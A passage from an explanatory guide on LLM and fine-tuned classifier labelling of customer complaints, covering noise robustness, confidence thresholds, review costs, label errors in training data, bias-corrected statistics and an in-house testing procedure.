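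Brom and Weigang also found that a single well-chosen typo could change Laya's answer even when its confidence had been 0.9999. But a cascade uses the confidence after the typo, which was 0.92, 0.90 and 0.33 in the three examples they print. A threshold of 0.95 would therefore have sent all three to the LLM. An attacker could still keep searching for edits that change the answer but leave the confidence high.

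### Two models in agreement

Another way to find doubtful cases is to run both models on every complaint and send it to a person when the models disagree. How well this works depends on how often the two make the same mistake. The table continues the example with noisy complaints, where the specialist is wrong on 20% and the LLM on 15%. In the first column, the models' errors are independent, and when both are wrong, they predict the same wrong department a third of the time. In the second column, both models are wrong on 12% of complaints and predict the same wrong department in 87% of those.

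| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints on which the models agree | 69% | 87% |
| Share of those with the right label | 99% | 88% |
| Complaints left for a person | 31% | 13% |

When the LLM and the fine-tuned model share errors, fewer texts go to a person for review, but the labels the two models agree on are hardly more accurate than the LLM's labels alone.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), LLMs that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models, so the overlap may grow as models improve.

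Both studies compared LLMs with each other. A specialist and an LLM learn from different data, so their errors may overlap less than those of two LLMs, which probably makes them a better check on each other. A team can measure the overlap by counting how often both models give the same wrong label on a few hundred labelled messages.

### Acting on a label automatically

Suppose the shop refunds a double charge automatically when the classifier is confident enough and otherwise puts the complaint in a queue for staff. If a person's review costs r, a wrong refund costs E, and reviewers are always right, acting automatically is cheaper when:

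(1 − p) × E < r, or p > 1 − r/E

If a review costs $1 and a wrong refund costs $20, an automatic decision is worthwhile only when p, the probability that the label is right, is at least 0.95. Suppose noise makes the classifier overconfident, so that its labels for borderline complaints with a stated probability of 0.95 are right only 88% of the time. Each automatic decision on these complaints then costs 0.12 × $20 = $2.40 on average, more than twice the cost of a review.

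Noise can also overload the review queue. If the shop gets 10,000 complaints a day and one person can review 200, reviewing 10% of them takes five people. If noise lowers the classifier's confidence and the share sent to review rises to 25%, it takes more than twelve. If noise causes errors without lowering the confidence, the queue stays the same length while more wrong refunds go out. A steady queue therefore doesn't show that the classifier is still accurate, so staff should also regularly check a random sample of the automatic decisions.

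The benefit of reviewing more cases falls quickly. In Brom and Weigang's tests on clean Portuguese requests, reviewing each model's least confident 10% of predictions caught 32 of Jev's 53 errors and 19 of fine-tuned Laya's 27. That took about 3 reviews per error for Jev and 5 for Laya. In the next 10%, it took about 6 reviews per error for Jev and 25 for Laya.

A threshold chosen because it meets its target on the calibration data will often miss it on other data, even without noise. In 147 of Brom and Weigang's 190 tests on matched data, thresholds chosen this way missed the target in more than 5% of repetitions. With Learn then Test, a method that accepts a threshold only if a statistical test supports it, thresholds missed the target in no more than 5% of repetitions in all 190.

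The safer method needs enough labeled messages. A classifier that is right exactly 99% of the time has a 0.99ⁿ chance of answering n messages in a row correctly, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. The shop therefore needs about 300 accepted messages with no errors to support a claim of 99% accuracy, or 59 for a claim of 95%. The safer threshold also accepts fewer cases. Rafe and Das report that for Jev on the 150 intents, an ordinary threshold for 5% errors accepted 93% of requests, while one chosen by Learn then Test accepted 53%.

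No method keeps a threshold reliable when the messages change. Brom and Weigang set thresholds for Jev in English, and these reliably met a 95% target in only 8 of 51 other language versions of the same requests. A threshold also doesn't reliably stop messages that belong to no department, such as a job application. In Rafe and Das, Jev's threshold let through 31% of requests outside the 150 intents, and adding a "none of these" option reduced this to 20%.

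### Using the labels as training data

A team can also use an LLM once, to label a few thousand messages, and train a cheap specialist on them. If the LLM misclassifies a message, the specialist trains on a wrong label. Khan and Misri fine-tuned a version of Laya on support messages that an LLM had written and labelled, and measured how many examples the specialist needed and how much label error it tolerated.

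| Training examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4% |
| 143 | 74.3% |
| 564 | 79.8% |
| 1,413 | 84.8% |
| 2,818 | 86.9% |

Reaching 82% took about 860 examples, or 24 per class. Khan and Misri then replaced some labels in the full set with wrong ones, using either a random class or the one the model most easily confuses with the right class.

| Wrong labels | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
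| 10%, random | −0.2 |
| 20%, random | −3.4 |
| 40%, random | −8.7 |
| 20%, easily confused answer | −7.4 |

The specialist was robust to random errors in its training data, at least up to 10%. Errors that followed a consistent pattern did more than twice as much damage at the same rate, perhaps because the wrong examples reinforced one another. Khan and Misri estimate that the 2,818 examples with 20% random errors were equivalent to about 1,100 clean ones, and those with 20% confusable errors to only about 455. Each figure comes from a single training run.

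An LLM's real mistakes are probably closer to mix-ups between easily confused answers. When a second LLM relabelled the test messages, it chose the easily confused answer in about half of its disagreements on multiple-choice questions. If an LLM consistently misreads one group's messages, as GPT-4o did with some Singlish, a specialist trained on its labels will learn the same mistake, and more labels from that LLM won't correct it.

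Wrong training labels also make any confidence threshold less reliable. The model trained on clean labels had an average confidence 6.6 points above its accuracy, but with 20% random label errors, average confidence was 12.3 points below accuracy. In a cascade, the specialist trained on those noisy labels would send the next model many cases that it could have handled itself.

The test messages came from the same LLM as the training messages. If the LLM made the same mistake in both, a specialist that copied the mistake was scored as correct. The results are a guide to how label errors affect training, but accuracy on real complaints would probably be lower. Testing on a few hundred human-labeled complaints would show how much lower.

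### When the labels become statistics

Researchers often care more about how common a category is than about individual labels. A classifier's errors don't cancel out in such counts, and if the errors differ between groups, they can make the groups appear to differ when they don't.

Suppose 10% of posts in each of two dialects contain a complaint. Sensitivity is the share of complaints that the classifier finds, and specificity is the share of other posts that it correctly leaves alone. The share of posts that it flags is:

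flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

The classifier handles the second dialect less well, with these results per 1,000 posts:

| | First dialect | Second dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Complaints found | 90 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Other posts wrongly flagged | 45 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| Flagged share | 13.5% | 17.0% |

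The second group seems to complain more, although the classifier misses more of its complaints. With 1,000 posts per group, the 3.5-point gap is already statistically significant at the 5% level. Collecting more posts would only make the false result look more certain. Either a specialist or an LLM can cause this problem, and overall accuracy doesn't reveal it.

Equal error rates can also mislead by shrinking real differences. If both groups had the first dialect's error rates, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 8.5 points.

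In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such errors change a study's conclusion. They had 18 LLMs redo 37 labelling tasks from published social science and tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, once with the human labels and once with each LLM's. The table shows how often the LLM's labels led to a different conclusion from the human labels.

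| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Found a difference where the human labels show none | 26% | 26% |
| Missed a difference that the human labels show | 32% | 59% |
| Found a difference in the opposite direction | 4% | 16% |
| Overall rate of wrong conclusions | 31% | 50% |

The overall rate gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference, so it doesn't mean that 31% of published findings based on LLM labels are wrong. For comparison, labels assigned at random led to wrong conclusions 53% of the time. Many of the LLMs' errors were in borderline cases, where a few changed labels can push a result across the significance threshold, but clear results sometimes changed too.

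Even with an F1 score of 93%, some combinations of model and prompt led to wrong conclusions half of the time on one task. A dishonest researcher could also pick the model and prompt that give the desired result. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination produced a statistically significant one. Baumann and colleagues didn't test specialists. They expect the same risks from them, but with fewer opportunities for manipulation, since a new prompt is quicker to write than a new training set.

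### Correcting the statistics with human labels

If people label a random sample of the texts, researchers can estimate the classifier's bias and remove it. Egami and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed such a correction, called design-based supervised learning. A related method is prediction-powered inference. For a simple share, the correction can take this form:

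corrected share = human share in sample + λ × (model's share in all texts − model's share in sample)

Here λ (lambda) is the weight given to the model's labels. Suppose the LLM flags 17% of 10,000 posts in the second dialect, and people label a random 500 of them. They find complaints in 11% of the sample, and the LLM flags 19% of it. The LLM flagged only 17% of all posts, so the sample probably contains a few too many complaints by chance. With λ = 0.45, the corrected share is 11 + 0.45 × (17 − 19) = 10.1%, close to the true 10%.

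The LLM's mistakes don't bias this estimate. As *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains, the LLM's two averages have the same expected value, so the term in brackets averages zero however wrong the labels are. This holds only if the sample is random, or if the researchers know each text's chance of selection and adjust for it. It would not hold if staff picked the interesting posts.

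The LLM's labels can make the estimate more precise, but only if they are accurate enough. In this example, the 500 human labels alone give a margin of error of about 2.6 points. Giving the LLM labels full weight (λ = 1) widens it to 2.9 points. The best weight is the covariance of the human and LLM labels divided by the variance of the LLM labels, which here is 0.063/0.141 = 0.45. With that weight, the 10,000 LLM labels narrow the margin to 2.2 points, about as much as 200 more human labels would.

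This helps explain why Baumann and colleagues had mixed results with such corrections. Without a correction, combining LLM labels with some human ones led to false differences 30% to 38% of the time. Confidence-driven inference, one of the corrections they tested, reduced this to the intended 5% with 100 human labels, and design-based supervised learning also reduced it substantially. But the corrected analyses missed real differences much more often, by up to 60 percentage points. Using 1,000 human labels without an LLM led to wrong conclusions about 20% of the time, which was better on average than any method that used LLM labels.

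*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests that experts typically need to label 5% to 10% of a collection to correct an estimate based on LLM labels. That may be enough to remove the bias, but detecting a small difference depends on the number of human labels, not their percentage. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found that keeping the LLM's full probabilities instead of only its top label can affect how precise the corrected estimate is. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists free packages that implement the corrections, including dsl for R and ppi_py for Python.

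### Testing on your own messages

Published tests rarely cover a team's own labels, customers and typing errors, so the team needs to run its own test. A few hundred messages are enough for a useful one.

1. Collect real errors. Draw a random sample of recent messages from every channel and record what share is noisy and in what way. That share is the s in the break-even calculation.
2. Make paired inputs. The best method is to take real noisy messages and have a person write a clean version of each. Adding artificial errors to clean messages is faster, but the errors should imitate the ones in the sample.
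3. Check the labels by hand. Someone should label both versions without seeing them side by side. If the right label differs, move the pair to a separate test of whether the model notices changes that matter.
4. Vary the prompt and the seed. Run the LLM with at least three sensible prompts, and train the specialist with at least three seeds. Send some identical messages twice to see how often the answer changes for no reason.
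5. Report accuracy on both versions and the flip rate, with intervals. If the system uses a threshold, also report the accuracy of the answers above it and the length of the queue. If staff see reasons for each label, check whether those stay the same too.
6. Repeat the test after every change of model, prompt or training data, including a change that the provider makes, and whenever the messages themselves change.

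Suppose a specialist goes from right to wrong on 40 of 500 pairs and from wrong to right on 15, with no other changes. Its accuracy drop is (40 − 15)/500 = 5 points. The 95% interval for the drop is:

5 ± 1.96 × 100 × √(40 + 15 − 25²/500) / 500 = 5 ± 2.9 points

The flip rate is 55/500 = 11%, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5% to 14.0%. The interval uses Wilson's method, which works better than the usual formula for small proportions. McNemar's test compares the 40 flips in one direction with the 15 in the other and gives a p-value of about 0.001, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance.

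The break-even point is much harder to estimate because it depends on two small differences in accuracy. Suppose the team in the invented case measures accuracy on 500 clean messages and a separate set of 500 noisy ones, and exactly one of the two models is right on 12% of the clean messages and 15% of the noisy ones. The interval around the break-even estimate of 44% then runs from roughly 20% to 70%. A shop with 10% noisy complaints could safely keep its specialist, but one with 40% would need a larger test or should decide on other grounds, such as cost.

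It helps to choose a new threshold for each repeated test. When Brom and Weigang simulated changes that made a classifier less accurate, choosing a new threshold on each new batch of labelled messages kept accuracy on target more often than the other methods they tried, including a more complex system that decided when to retrain the model.
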